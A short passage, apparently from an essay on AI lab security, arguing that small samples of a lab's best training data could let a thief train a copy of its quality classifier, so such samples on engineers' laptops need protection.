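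The finished corpus is the easiest item to watch, but a lab also has to control small samples of it. Li and colleagues needed only about 200,000 good examples to train DCLM's classifier, which would take up about 0.6 gigabytes if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. A thief who took that much text from a lab's best quality tier could train a rough copy of the lab's classifier. Samples on engineers' laptops therefore need almost as much protection as the classifier.
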